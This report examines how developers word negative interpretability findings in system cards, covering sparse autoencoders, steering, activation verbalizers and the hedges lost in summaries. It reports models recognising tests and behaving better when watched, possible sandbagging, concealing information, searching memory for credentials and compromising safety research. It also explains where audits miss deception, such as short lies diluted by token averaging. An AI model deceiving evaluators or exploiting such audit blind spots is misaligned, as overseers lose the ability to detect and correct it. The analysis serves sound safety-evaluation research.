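# How AI developers word negative interpretability findings in system cards and alignment audits

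## System cards, alignment audits and the tools that look inside a model

A system card is the report that a developer publishes with an AI model, describing the model's abilities, the safety tests it went through and the problems that remain. Anthropic's card for its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, was close to 150 pages long, and its card for Claude Fable 5.1 a year later was more than 200. Since 2025 some cards have also included evidence from researchers who examined the numbers inside the model as well as the text it writes. Some of this evidence consists of negative findings, which are reports that researchers looked for something and did not find it. In its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, Anthropic reported that one analysis "surfaced no deception or secrecy-related features". How strong such evidence is depends on what a feature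 is and how researchers search for one.

Several large companies publish system cards or similar documents. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) lists OpenAI's cards for its main models, a library of 22 cards from Meta on systems such as those that rank posts on Facebook and Instagram, Microsoft's "Transparency Notes", and Google's model cards and safety documents. Companies that build on a model read these documents to learn its known weaknesses and decide which controls of their own to add.

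Other readers have more at stake but less information. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) name users, insurers, investors and policymakers, and argue that public information rarely includes the exact conditions of an evaluation or shows whether a company softened or withheld bad news. A few outsiders study the cards closely. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula's researchers concluded that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, and that Anthropic had reported some declines in safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline".

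The developer also relies on its own assessment. One step of the argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely "given our alignment assessment". A reported negative finding can therefore become a premise in an argument about catastrophic risk.

That assessment is an alignment audit, an investigation by the developer or an outsider of whether a model has unwanted goals or dispositions. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes the task as looking for "hidden or unintended behaviors". Anthropic carried out its first broad assessment of this kind on Claude Opus 4 in 2025, checking for behaviors such as lying and pursuing hidden goals. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it combined its own tests with tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator.

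Most of this work is black-box, which means that auditors put the model in various situations and read what it writes. The weakness of this approach was clear with Sonnet 4.5. In about 13% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated auditor, the model refused to play along or remarked that the situation looked like a test, and it generally behaved unusually well once it had noticed. That good behaviour is a poor guide to what the model does when it sees no test. White-box methods examine the model's activations or weights, and could in principle reveal a problem that never shows in the output.

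### Activations and the sparse autoencoder

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for that token, often thousands of them, called activations. Together they form a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

A single number in an activation vector rarely has a meaning that a person could name, so researchers look for meaning in directions instead. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes the standard picture, in which each property of the text, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog", has its own direction. The activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its property. A network can represent more properties than it has dimensions, but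 some directions then overlap, and a reading along one of them also picks up a little of the others it overlaps with.

Nobody knows the true list of directions in a trained language model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that estimates a list from data. An activation vector x goes in. For each item in its dictionary, the SAE takes a weighted sum of the numbers in x, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero:

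fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Each item in the dictionary is a feature, and fᵢ is the strength with which feature i is active. On any one token nearly all of these values are zero. The SAE then rebuilds the vector from the few features that are active, as a weighted sum of their dictionary directions d plus a constant b:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The researcher chooses n, the dictionary size, before training. Training then adjusts everything else, over a very large collection of activation vectors, to make this quantity small:

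loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its price: a higher λ gives fewer active features and a rougher copy. The directions have to keep a fixed length, since otherwise training could lower the penalty for free by shrinking every f and lengthening every d. (Some newer designs drop the penalty and simply cap the number of active features.)

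A toy case shows the two terms at work. Let the activations have only two dimensions, let b be zero and λ be 0.1, and let the dictionary hold three features: French text, with direction (1, 0); a mention of a dog, with direction (0, 1); and a false statement, with direction (0.6, 0.8). The activation vector (2.2, 1.6) comes in. Here are three ways of describing it:

| Active features | Rebuilt vector | Error | Penalty | Loss |
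|---|---|---|---|---|
| French at 1, false statement at 2 | (2.2, 1.6) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| French at 2.2, dog at 1.6 | (2.2, 1.6) | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| False statement alone at 2.6 | (1.56, 2.08) | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.90 |

The first two descriptions rebuild the vector perfectly, but the first has a lower penalty, so training moves the SAE towards representing this token as part of a false statement in French. The single-feature description has the lowest penalty, but its error outweighs that advantage. The loss doesn't measure meaning or safety. A direction gets into the dictionary because it helps rebuild activations at a low penalty, whether or not an auditor would care about it.

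### How features get their labels

The feature names in the toy case came from outside the SAE. A real SAE returns numbered features, so someone has to work out what each one represents.

In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, Anthropic based each feature's label on the texts where the feature is active and the output tokens it promotes. To find those tokens, researchers pass the feature's direction through the model's final matrix, which turns activations into a score for every possible next token, and take the tokens with the highest scores. Feature 462980 was strongly active on false statements and fabricated terms, and it promoted "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", so its label was "Fake or suspicious content". A language model wrote most of the labels, and people wrote them for selected features of interest.

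A feature label is therefore a short guess, based on a sample of the places where the feature is active. Some guesses are harder than others. For example, Anthropic gave the label "Rationalism and AI safety" to a feature that was active on discussions of AI safety and on text about a particular internet community, and that promoted both "AI" and "Reddit". Anyone who searches a list of labels for features related to deception depends on the labeller having chosen a word they would notice.

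Shi and colleagues point out that people may be able to describe a feature well in words even if the network doesn't use it. They also cite a result in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Clear labels are therefore fairly weak evidence that an SAE's dictionary matches the concepts the model uses.

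### Probes, steering and descriptions in words

An SAE learns its features without researchers choosing the concepts in advance. A probe, by contrast, is a simple classifier or direction that researchers build from labelled examples to detect one concept they have chosen. For example, a probe for honesty might separate the activations on honest answers from those on dishonest ones. A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the activations, but the model may not use it, so Shi and colleagues place this result near the bottom of their scale of evidence.

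Steering tests whether a direction in a model's activations affects its behaviour. Researchers add or subtract the direction while the model is writing and see what changes. Anthropic found that the strength has to be tuned, because steering too weakly has almost no effect and steering too strongly makes the model incoherent.

The newest tools, activation verbalizers, are models trained to describe an activation in ordinary language. Sheshadri and colleagues used one, an "activation oracle", to generate five descriptions at each token. Verbalizers need no fixed dictionary of concepts, but someone still has to judge whether a fluent description is true.

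### White-box work in system cards since 2025

Researchers had used SAEs, probes and steering for some years before such work appeared in release documents. Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the first to examine a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) in this way before release. It was right to qualify the claim, since a competitor could have done the same without disclosing it. Anthropic mainly used an SAE to compare versions of the model saved at different points in its training, and steering to see how the model behaved when its recognition of tests was weaker.

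Anthropic has continued the practice with different tools. In the summary of its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic cited "interpretability analyses" as evidence that the model was aware it was breaking rules. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 relies on a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns an activation into a written explanation. A Claude-based investigator reads a transcript and uses the NLA to look for places where the model's internal state differs from what it wrote. Anthropic had used the same method for Claude Opus 5. The November card for the next version also has a white-box section, which Mowshowitz (2026) covers in a long review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

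The change of tool affects what a negative finding means. Developers who write "we found nothing" after using an SAE are reporting on a fixed list of numbered features and their labels, while those who used an NLA are reporting on sentences that one model generated and another model, or a person, read.

### Three meanings of "we found nothing"

Suppose a card contains the sentence "we found no features related to deception". At least three quite different situations could lie behind it.

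A negative finding can mean that the model has no internal representation of the kind that worried the auditors, and that their search would have found one if it existed. This reading is reassuring but very hard to confirm for a commercial model, because nobody has an independent list of what the model contains. Researchers can get round this by building test cases. Sheshadri and colleagues planted a hidden behaviour in each of their 56 models, so an audit that finds nothing in one of them has missed something.

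*The search could not have detected it.* If we delete the false-statement feature from the toy dictionary, the remaining features still reconstruct the vector (2.2, 1.6) with zero error, as French at 2.2 and dog at 1.6. Both labels look sensible, and an auditor who reads them learns that the text is in French and mentions a dog. Nothing in the output suggests that a concept is missing. Real dictionaries have subtler versions of this problem. For example, a general feature can stay at zero on some of its cases because a narrower feature covers them, which researchers call absorption. A misleading label would also hide a feature.

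A search may find nothing because nobody looked in the right place. Anthropic trained the SAE for its Sonnet 4.5 comparison on the model's middle layer, so finding nothing there does not rule out a representation that appears only in an early or late layer. In the September 2026 analysis, Anthropic applied its NLA only to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, and took all the activations from an early snapshot of the model. Negative findings from that analysis so do not cover the released version or transcripts that monitoring had not flagged.

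A reader cannot tell from the wording of a negative finding alone whether the tool could not detect what the auditors were looking for or whether they never ran it on the relevant layer or model snapshot. If the tool could not detect it, more data from the same tool will not help, and the auditors need to test the tool on cases where they know the answer or switch to another. If they never ran it on that layer or snapshot, the tool may be adequate, and they need to run it there or report that they didn't.

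## The wording of negative findings in published documents, 2025 to 2026

Between September 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic published at least ten negative findings that were based on white-box methods or summarized an assessment that partly used them. Three are in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, three are in the November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5, and four are in the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a small number of partners because of its ability to find and exploit security flaws.

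The table lists the denials from narrowest to broadest. Sandbagging, in the fourth row, means deliberately underperforming on a test of dangerous abilities, for instance to avoid tighter safeguards. A misaligned goal is one that a model pursues against its developer's intentions.

| Card and date | Words used | What Anthropic denies | Instrument named | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | "surfaced no deception or secrecy-related features" | A kind of feature in the output of one analysis | Analysis of SAE features that changed over training | "far from airtight" |
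| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, April 2026 | "no concerning features were active" | A bad intention during one database query | SAE features | "suggesting" |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, April 2026 | no "clear evidence that the model knew its actions were explicitly wrong" | Knowledge of wrongdoing during one search for login credentials | SAE and activation verbalizer | "clear", "explicitly" |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5, November 2025 | "no evidence of sandbagging on certain biology evaluations" | Deliberate underperformance on some tests | An "interpretability investigation" | "preliminary", "certain" |
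| Anthropic, Opus 4.5, November 2025 | "not masking bad behavior to a significant degree" | That reasoning about tests hides misbehaviour | "a suite of interpretability methods" | "to a significant degree" |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5, November 2025 | "do not reflect a broader propensity to mislead users about these topics" | A disposition to mislead | "interpretability tools" and a review of training data | "we believe" |
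| Anthropic, Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | "no evidence that the model engages in sophisticated strategic deception" | A disposition to deceive | None in the sentence | "far from airtight", in the next sentence |
| Anthropic, Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | no "hidden goals that could lead to significant intentional harm" | A class of goals, anywhere in the model | None | "We believe" |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, 24-hour review before internal use | "no evidence of coherent misaligned goals" | A class of goals, in an early snapshot | None in the sentence | A separate list of limitations |
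| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, key findings | "do not find significant evidence of coherent misaligned goals" | A class of goals, anywhere in the model | None | "significant", "coherent" |

Anthropic named specific tools in its denials about a single output or episode. For Opus 4.5 it referred only to interpretability in general, and in the four broadest denials it named no tool in the sentence. This is partly unavoidable, since a conclusion about a whole model draws on many kinds of evidence. But it makes the evidence hardest to trace for the sentences that matter most to outside readers.

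### Denials that rest on other evidence

Anthropic's cards contain other denials that sound as if they were based on the model's internals. In the Opus 4.5 card, for example, Anthropic reported no signs of "steganographic reasoning", which is visible reasoning that hides secret reasoning. Researchers tested for this by comparing scores and did not examine activations. They trained one copy of the base model on reasoning text from an earlier snapshot, and another on an older model's paraphrases of the same text. Paraphrasing should erase most of any code hidden in the phrasing. Both copies did about equally well on a mathematics exam, so the phrasing probably carried little hidden information.

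Readers can also misinterpret monitoring results. In its September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that its monitoring had found no sandbagging, openly malicious behaviour or sustained strategic deceit. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic used almost the same sentence to describe the results of an automated pipeline that screened the model's completions. A reader who saw the September sentence next to a discussion of white-box tools could easily mistake it for a finding about the model's internal state.

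Some summaries state a conclusion without naming the method behind it. In the executive summary of its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties". The word "new" makes this a comparison with Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk the company had rated very low, so the sentence would still be true if both models shared a problem. The alignment paragraph of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, the launch announcement for those two models, names its method, an automated alignment assessment. It reports a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8, and mentions no evidence from the models' internals.

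In the abstract of the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic listed activation oracles, SAE features and attribution graphs (maps of how features influence one another and the output) as "practical tools for investigating model behavior". It then called the model well aligned and said that increases in a few kinds of misbehaviour had not affected its decision to deploy, but it did not link either conclusion to any of the tools. Readers of the abstract learn that researchers looked inside the model, but not what they found or failed to find.

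According to the technology site allthings.how, researchers working on Claude Opus 4.7 suppressed the model's internal recognition of tests and saw a larger increase in deceptive behaviour than in earlier models. Anthropic reported that this needed further work and that it had not fully resolved it before release. At least one card therefore includes a white-box result that weakens the developer's case, which is some evidence that Anthropic does not publish only reassuring results.

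A system card with no white-box section supports no conclusion in either direction about a model's internals. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, for example, has a section on systematic deception and hidden goals but lists none on the models' internals. That absence does not show that researchers examined the internals and found nothing.

### What a broader denial has to assume

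The narrowest denial in the table concerns Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic ranked features by how much their activity changed between an early snapshot and the final model, and reported that no features related to deception or secrecy had come up. Anyone with the full ranking could check this claim, but it could be true even of a model that constantly deceives people, because it covers only the ranking.

The list supports a claim about the model's internal state only if we accept three further premises. The dictionary must contain a feature for the kind of deception in question, an auditor must be able to recognise it from its label, and the analysis must be able to find it. For example, a ranking by change will miss a feature that was equally active in both snapshots, even if it was highly active.

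A negative finding about a single episode also depends on a suitable feature dictionary and good labels. Anthropic noted that "no concerning features were active" as Mythos Preview wrote its query, and concluded that the model had come across a forbidden answer by accident. This inference holds only if the dictionary had a feature for seeking such an answer on purpose, so Anthropic's word "suggesting" is about as strong as the evidence allows.

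Dispositions are harder to rule out because they cover untested situations. The tested situations have to resemble the ones that matter, and the model must not have behaved better because it detected the test. The second assumption is doubtful for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic found that its outputs mentioned the test more than 80% of the time on 100 synthetic scenarios that gave it a chance to misbehave, and every time on 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but only 10% of the time on scenarios about financial crime. If a model has detected a test, an absence of deception-related features is weak evidence about what it represents when it treats the stakes as real.

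The researchers knew this and tried to get round it by steering. They suppressed various directions linked to recognising tests and reran the 100 scenarios. Misaligned actions rose from none to at most 8 or 9%, depending on the direction, while suppressing ten random features produced none. Across the steering experiments, the misbehaviour was mostly compliance with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, not pursuit of the model's own goals. This seems like better evidence against strategic deception than the feature ranking, since a model hiding a goal from its testers might well reveal it once it stopped believing it was being tested. But the evidence depends on the steering having removed that belief, and a model can stop mentioning a test while still recognising it.

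Claims about the whole model depend on at least two more assumptions, that the auditors thought of every dangerous disposition and that the versions they examined behave like the released model. The white-box analyses in the Mythos Preview card used various early versions, and Anthropic warned that the behaviour of those versions might not fully represent that of the final one. Anthropic noted among the open questions for Sonnet 4.5 that the model's alignment evaluations had not included image inputs.

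Getting from the feature ranking to a claim about the whole model therefore takes seven premises. If each had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, all seven would hold with probability 0.9⁷, or about 48%. The numbers are invented, and real premises would be correlated, but the example shows that an inference can be weak even when each premise is likely to hold. If a premise fails, the broad denial may still be true, but the white-box result is no longer a reason to believe it.

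Anthropic doesn't base its conclusions on white-box evidence alone. For Mythos Preview, it also generated tens or hundreds of thousands of test transcripts, had experts read hundreds or thousands, and automatically screened a significant fraction of the transcripts from reinforcement learning. This other evidence may support the broad denials well. But readers can't tell how much the white-box evidence added, so they can't tell how much less confident to be if it turns out to be poor.

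A broad denial can accompany a narrow positive finding. In one test, an early snapshot of Opus 4.5 received simulated web search results saying that Anthropic had shut down its interpretability research amid a scandal. The model left this out and wrote a false summary. Using an SAE with about 3 million features, Anthropic found active features that it had labelled "holding back one's true thoughts" and "fake explanations". The researchers concluded that the model internally represented its omission as a form of concealment or deception.

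They nevertheless denied a "broader propensity to mislead users about these topics", because features for prompt injection were also active. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the model reads. The model seems to have taken the search results for such an attack, and training had taught it to ignore suspicious material, often without mentioning it. This is plausible, but the denial now depends on an explanation of why the concealment features were active, whereas the denial for Sonnet 4.5 depended partly on finding no such features. Since an active deception-related feature doesn't automatically count against a model, readers need to know what evidence would.

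### "Clear", "significant" and "coherent"

Anthropic expresses its thresholds mostly through adjectives, such as "clear". In the login credentials episode, Mythos Preview searched a running program's memory for secrets it had not been given. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active, and the verbalizer described an attempt to extract secrets. Anthropic concluded that both tools gave some indication that the model was aware its actions might be unsafe or cross boundaries, but that neither gave "clear" evidence that it knew they were "explicitly wrong".

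The nearest thing to a standard for what would count as clear is in the card's general description of the verbalizer. Anthropic regards consistent mentions of a concept, especially at several token positions, as "solid evidence" that the activations represent it. This is useful, but it gives no number of positions and covers only whether a concept is present at all. A model that reads a news story about theft will represent theft, so knowing that its own action is wrong must require more than representing the concept. The researchers did not specify what else it requires.

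Anthropic stated that it did "not find significant evidence of coherent misaligned goals". No statistical test accompanies the statement, so "significant" presumably has its ordinary meaning rather than its statistical one. If so, the researchers may have seen some evidence and judged it minor.

The same card also contains a less qualified version of this denial. Before letting staff use an early version of Mythos Preview in agentic tools, Anthropic held it back for 24 hours while a team from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen lightweight checks, including an automated audit that used steering to suppress the model's recognition of tests. The team found "no evidence of coherent misaligned goals". The key findings of the full assessment use the more cautious phrase "significant evidence", even though that assessment took many hundreds of hours of expert time.

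Right after reporting the result of the 24-hour review, Anthropic called it a coarse check and admitted that the team had not put enough pressure on the model in long agentic sessions. The most concerning behaviours emerged only later, through monitored internal use. They don't refute the original statement, because Anthropic classes them as attempts to finish a task by unwanted means. But since the review missed them, its failure to find a goal that the model might be actively concealing is weak evidence that no such goal exists.

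"Coherent" is probably the most important word in the table, but the key findings do not define it. The best guide to its meaning is an earlier passage in which Anthropic wrote that the worst incidents reflected attempts to solve the user's task and not "any unrelated hidden goal". On that reading, a model that conceals its actions to complete a coding job does not have a coherent misaligned goal, but a model that did so across many unrelated jobs for the same private goal presumably would. Anthropic does not say how many jobs it would take, or how consistent the goal would have to be.

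The distinction is sensible because recklessness in pursuit of a task and a stable hidden aim call for different safeguards, and a hidden aim is much more frightening. But people who read only the denial may think it covers more than it does. In the same list of key findings, Anthropic reported that its tools regularly revealed representations of rule violation, concealment and strategic manipulation during unwanted actions, which is consistent with the denial only because the denial includes the word "coherent".

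The phrase "no clear evidence" is vague, but it seems more honest than "no evidence", which would be false for almost any model. Feature labels are rough, and features are often active for harmless reasons. In Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that a feature for fraud or deception was active during completely benign roleplay. With millions of features and thousands of transcripts, some feature with a concerning label will nearly always be active somewhere. That is a reason to have a threshold for what counts as clear evidence, but it doesn't justify leaving the threshold unstated.

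Anthropic has stated thresholds elsewhere in the same documents. When it checked whether Opus 4.5 was getting worse at dangerous-capability tests during training, it defined a substantial decline as an earlier snapshot's 30th-percentile score, over 30 trials, exceeding a later snapshot's 70th-percentile score. This rule is useful because readers can dispute it. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic sorted the model's turns in audit transcripts by whether they showed awareness of being tested. It reported that 83.0% showed no signs, 7.6% showed some and 9.4% were ambiguous. Misaligned goals are harder to count, but a developer could at least list the ambiguous cases.

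### Which qualifications survive in the summaries

System cards run to hundreds of pages, and many people will read only the summary. This report therefore compares how a few findings are worded in the detailed section and in the summary.

Anthropic addressed deception in Sonnet 4.5 three times, in different words. In one statement, at the start of the white-box section, it reported no evidence of strategic deception and no deception-related features, and added that the experiments were "far from airtight". In another, at the end of that section, it claimed only that strategic deception is "not needed to account for" the effect of test recognition on behaviour, because recognising a test could remind the model of its principles. This more modest claim is the best supported because it requires only that a simpler explanation exists.

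The summary at the front of the alignment chapter has the boldest version. In a bullet point about the stability of the model's persona, Anthropic stated its belief that the model has no hidden goals that could lead to significant intentional harm. "We believe" marks this as a judgement, and "significant intentional harm" narrows it. But the summary omits the remark about airtightness and any indication of which evidence the belief rests on. The chapter's conclusions draw on many sources, including outside testers, so Anthropic may have had good grounds for the stronger claim, but a reader can't tell from the summary whether it did.

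The wording of the steering result changed less between the detailed conclusions and the summary. In the detailed conclusions, Anthropic described the steered model's alignment as "at least comparable to, and typically better than" that of earlier models. In the summary, it wrote that the model's worst rates of misbehaviour were "still lower than predecessor models". Results on the 100 synthetic scenarios support "lower", with a maximum of 8 or 9% for the steered model against about 11% for Claude Sonnet 4, but Anthropic's claim about the experiments as a whole was the weaker "at least comparable".

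In its main check for sandbagging in Opus 4.5, Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts at random from dangerous-capability tests and had an older model grade each one for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness. One evaluation had high refusal rates on two snapshots. A researcher reviewed the other transcripts the grader had flagged as suspicious and attributed all the flags to grader error. The system card includes an unusually frank admission that the check would probably have missed subtle sandbagging that the model never put into words. Anthropic thought such behaviour unlikely in current models, citing "preliminary" interpretability work that had found no evidence of it on "certain" biology tests.

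In the key findings, Anthropic reworded this as "We saw no signs of sandbagging" of a kind that would affect decisions under its policy on catastrophic risks. It kept a caveat about refusals in two snapshots but dropped "preliminary", "certain", and the admission about what the check would miss. The white-box work matters because it addresses sandbagging that never shows up in text, which the main check misses. A reader who knew that the white-box work was preliminary and covered only some biology tests would probably trust the summary much less.

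The Mythos Preview card seems to change its unit of measurement between the detailed section and the key findings. Researchers used the verbalizer to look for unspoken awareness of tests in the automated audits, where one investigation can contain dozens of separate conversations. In the detailed section, Anthropic reported that 71.3% of conversations showed no unspoken awareness, but that a majority of full investigation transcripts contained some. It added that conversations late in an investigation, which sometimes discuss the test openly, might partly explain this. In the key findings, Anthropic wrote that the model privately considers the possibility of a test "in about 29% of transcripts", a figure that seems to refer to the other 28.7% of conversations.

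Since 71.3% and 29% add up to almost exactly 100%, the summary figure very probably refers to conversations. Someone who took "transcripts" to mean whole investigations would think that most investigations showed no awareness, when most showed some. The figure matters because Anthropic called the rate "low enough", together with other evidence, to give it a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in unusual cases.

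Anthropic's summaries keep some qualifications, and omitting the others doesn't always make the model look better. In the key findings for Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model partly conflates roleplay with fraud, and added that the training environments behind this could have led to worse behaviour in future models. It left out the remark that it "cannot rule out" that the model regarded the roleplay as deceptive. In the Sonnet 4.5 summary, Anthropic wrote plainly that the model's recognition of tests left residual doubt about several results. A key finding for Mythos Preview is that the model often recognises transgressive actions as such while taking them. Anthropic stated this finding without the caveat that the white-box analyses used early versions, although the finding reflects badly on the model.

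Most of these changes seem to come from ordinary summarizing, with no obvious intent to mislead. Together they still matter, because Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report relies on the alignment assessment for a step in its argument. To learn how far that step depends on a preliminary investigation, or on an SAE trained on an early snapshot, a reader has to go back through the key findings to the detailed sections.

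### Outside critics and other developers

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside review posted on the forum LessWrong, asks whether the card's tests measure what they are meant to measure. It praises the card as thorough and honest about its limits but raises a similar concern, that some verdicts are "more confident than the methods warrant". One reason it gives is that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down. Another is that most of the evaluators come from the same model family, so they may agree because they share assumptions.

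White-box methods address the first objection in principle but remain open to the second. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained an earlier version of that model as the activation verbalizer and used a Claude-based pipeline to sort the transcripts that the model's features had flagged. If Claude models fail to recognize some kind of deception, these tools may well miss it too.

Simula researchers reviewed the June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without testing the models, and made a broader complaint about its reporting. Their main example of a quietly reported decline in safety was a UK AI Security Institute finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. They also noted that the model and its safeguards had become worse at blocking prompt injections, and that the model handled self-harm risks less well. The card disclosed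 all of this, but the researchers objected to the emphasis, which they called the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model as better than the evidence shows.

Simula's examples are positive findings that got too little prominence, while the cases above are mostly negative findings summarized without their hedges. The effect on someone who reads only the summary is much the same. However, someone who reads the full document can find the seven-fold increase on page 150 and judge it, but may find no number to help them judge "no significant evidence of coherent misaligned goals", because nobody has measured how often the search would have found such goals if they existed.

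All ten denials in the table are Anthropic's, but that doesn't show it is the worst offender. Simula found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and similar limitations in the cards it reviewed from OpenAI and Google. It credited Anthropic with giving more information than either on comparisons with competitors' models and on test material that had leaked into training data. The findings Simula highlighted don't cover evidence from model internals, so they don't settle how the three companies compare on that. Publishing white-box findings, hedged or not, lets critics examine them, and a company hasn't shown that its models are any safer by publishing none.

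## How a search for changed features produced one "no evidence" statement

Of the ten negative findings, the one about Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the easiest to examine, because Anthropic described most of the search behind it. In the white-box section of the card, Anthropic reported "no evidence that the model engages in sophisticated strategic deception" or wants to "fool" its evaluators. Its analysis of features changing over training had "surfaced no deception or secrecy-related features". Anthropic added in brackets that the experiments were "far from airtight", so "absence of evidence does not conclusively rule this hypothesis out".

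The researchers designed that analysis to find any changes training had made inside the model, not to look for deception. The lack of deception-related features was a by-product of that search. Researchers call this kind of comparison model diffing. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes it as a young field that still lacks consensus and mature tools.

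### How Anthropic built the ranking

Anthropic trained one SAE on the middle layer of one snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. Because an SAE fitted to one snapshot might describe another badly, the researchers tested it on other snapshots and found that its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable. But both measures summarize many tokens, so a new representation that the model uses on only a few of them would barely affect either.

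Other methods let the dictionary change with the model. A crosscoder learns one dictionary from both models, with a pair of directions for each feature, so it can pick out features that only one of the models has. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) mentions another approach, which is to keep training the SAE on the later model and track how its features move. Anthropic's simpler choice was still defensible because, according to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to recover subtle changes from fine-tuning.

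Anthropic then ran an early post-training snapshot and the final model on eight datasets. Four gave the model chances to misbehave: synthetic honeypots (invented scenarios that tempt the model into a bad action), research sabotage, financial crime and blackmail. One asked for the model's opinions, and one tested sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The last two, random pretraining documents and generic chat questions, served mainly as controls. The researchers measured activations only on the prompts for the honeypots, but included the model's responses for the other misalignment tests.

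For each feature i, they averaged its strength f over all the tokens in a dataset and compared the two snapshots:

Δᵢ = (average of fᵢ in the final model) − (average of fᵢ in the early snapshot)

Anthropic describes this calculation only in words. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the same kind of difference for pairs of fine-tuned models.

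The researchers sorted the features by how much they had changed and read the labels. The card lists the ten largest increases for six of the eight datasets and describes a few of the largest decreases. Anthropic did not report how far down the lists the researchers read, so "surfaced" might refer to ten features per dataset or to thousands.

### What rose and what fell

The ten features that rose most on the misalignment tests included several for fake or fictional content, and Anthropic singled out four of these. A dash means the feature was not in the top ten.

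| Feature label | Honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |

Anthropic took these increases as a sign that the model's internal recognition of test scenarios had grown stronger during training. The honeypot column is the best evidence for this. The researchers measured only the prompts for that column, so the model's remarks about being tested cannot explain the increase.

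Two of the decreases were reassuring. One was in a feature active on the output of "mystical"-sounding and often harmful AI personas, and the other was in a feature active on jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety training) that describe misaligned AIs. The largest decrease on the opinion questions was less reassuring. It was in a feature representing AI self-reflection, and Anthropic suggested that post-training might have made the model less inclined to reflect when asked about itself.

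The finding that the lists contained nothing related to deception depends partly on how we read the label at the top of two of them, "Fake or suspicious content". That feature is active on false statements and promotes the word "fraud", so a reader could count it as deception-related. Anthropic was probably right not to count it, since its activation rose on prompts that the model had not written, and suppressing it made the model mention tests less often. But this was a judgement, and the opposite judgement would have made the finding positive.

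### Deception that would not reach the top of the list

Ranking features by how much they changed leaves out those that stayed equally active. This matters for deception because text about lying appears throughout pretraining, and the early snapshot was taken after pretraining. If the model already tended to deceive people at that point and continued to, there would be no increase to rank. The comparison therefore tests whether later training strengthened the representation of deception on these datasets, which is a much narrower question than whether the model deceives.

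Even careful readers can miss the difference between a feature that did not become more active and one that was not active at all. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment*, Mowshowitz summarizes the optimistic case as resting on a combination of detection methods, "including deception not firing". Anthropic did not report that result. It ranked features by how much their activity increased, so a deception feature could have been active throughout without ranking high.

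Averaging over tokens is another problem, because a lie can be short. Suppose that a feature for concealment is inactive in the early snapshot. In the final model, it reaches strength 20 on the 5 tokens, out of 4,000, where the model settles on what to leave out. Suppose also that a formatting feature rises from 1.0 to 1.3 on every token. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is general:

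concealment: (5 × 20) / 4,000 = 0.025

formatting: (4,000 × 0.3) / 4,000 = 0.3

The formatting feature's average is twelve times the concealment feature's. The concealment feature would have to be active on 60 tokens to match it. If the model told its lie in only one transcript out of ten, the concealment feature's average would fall to 0.0025.

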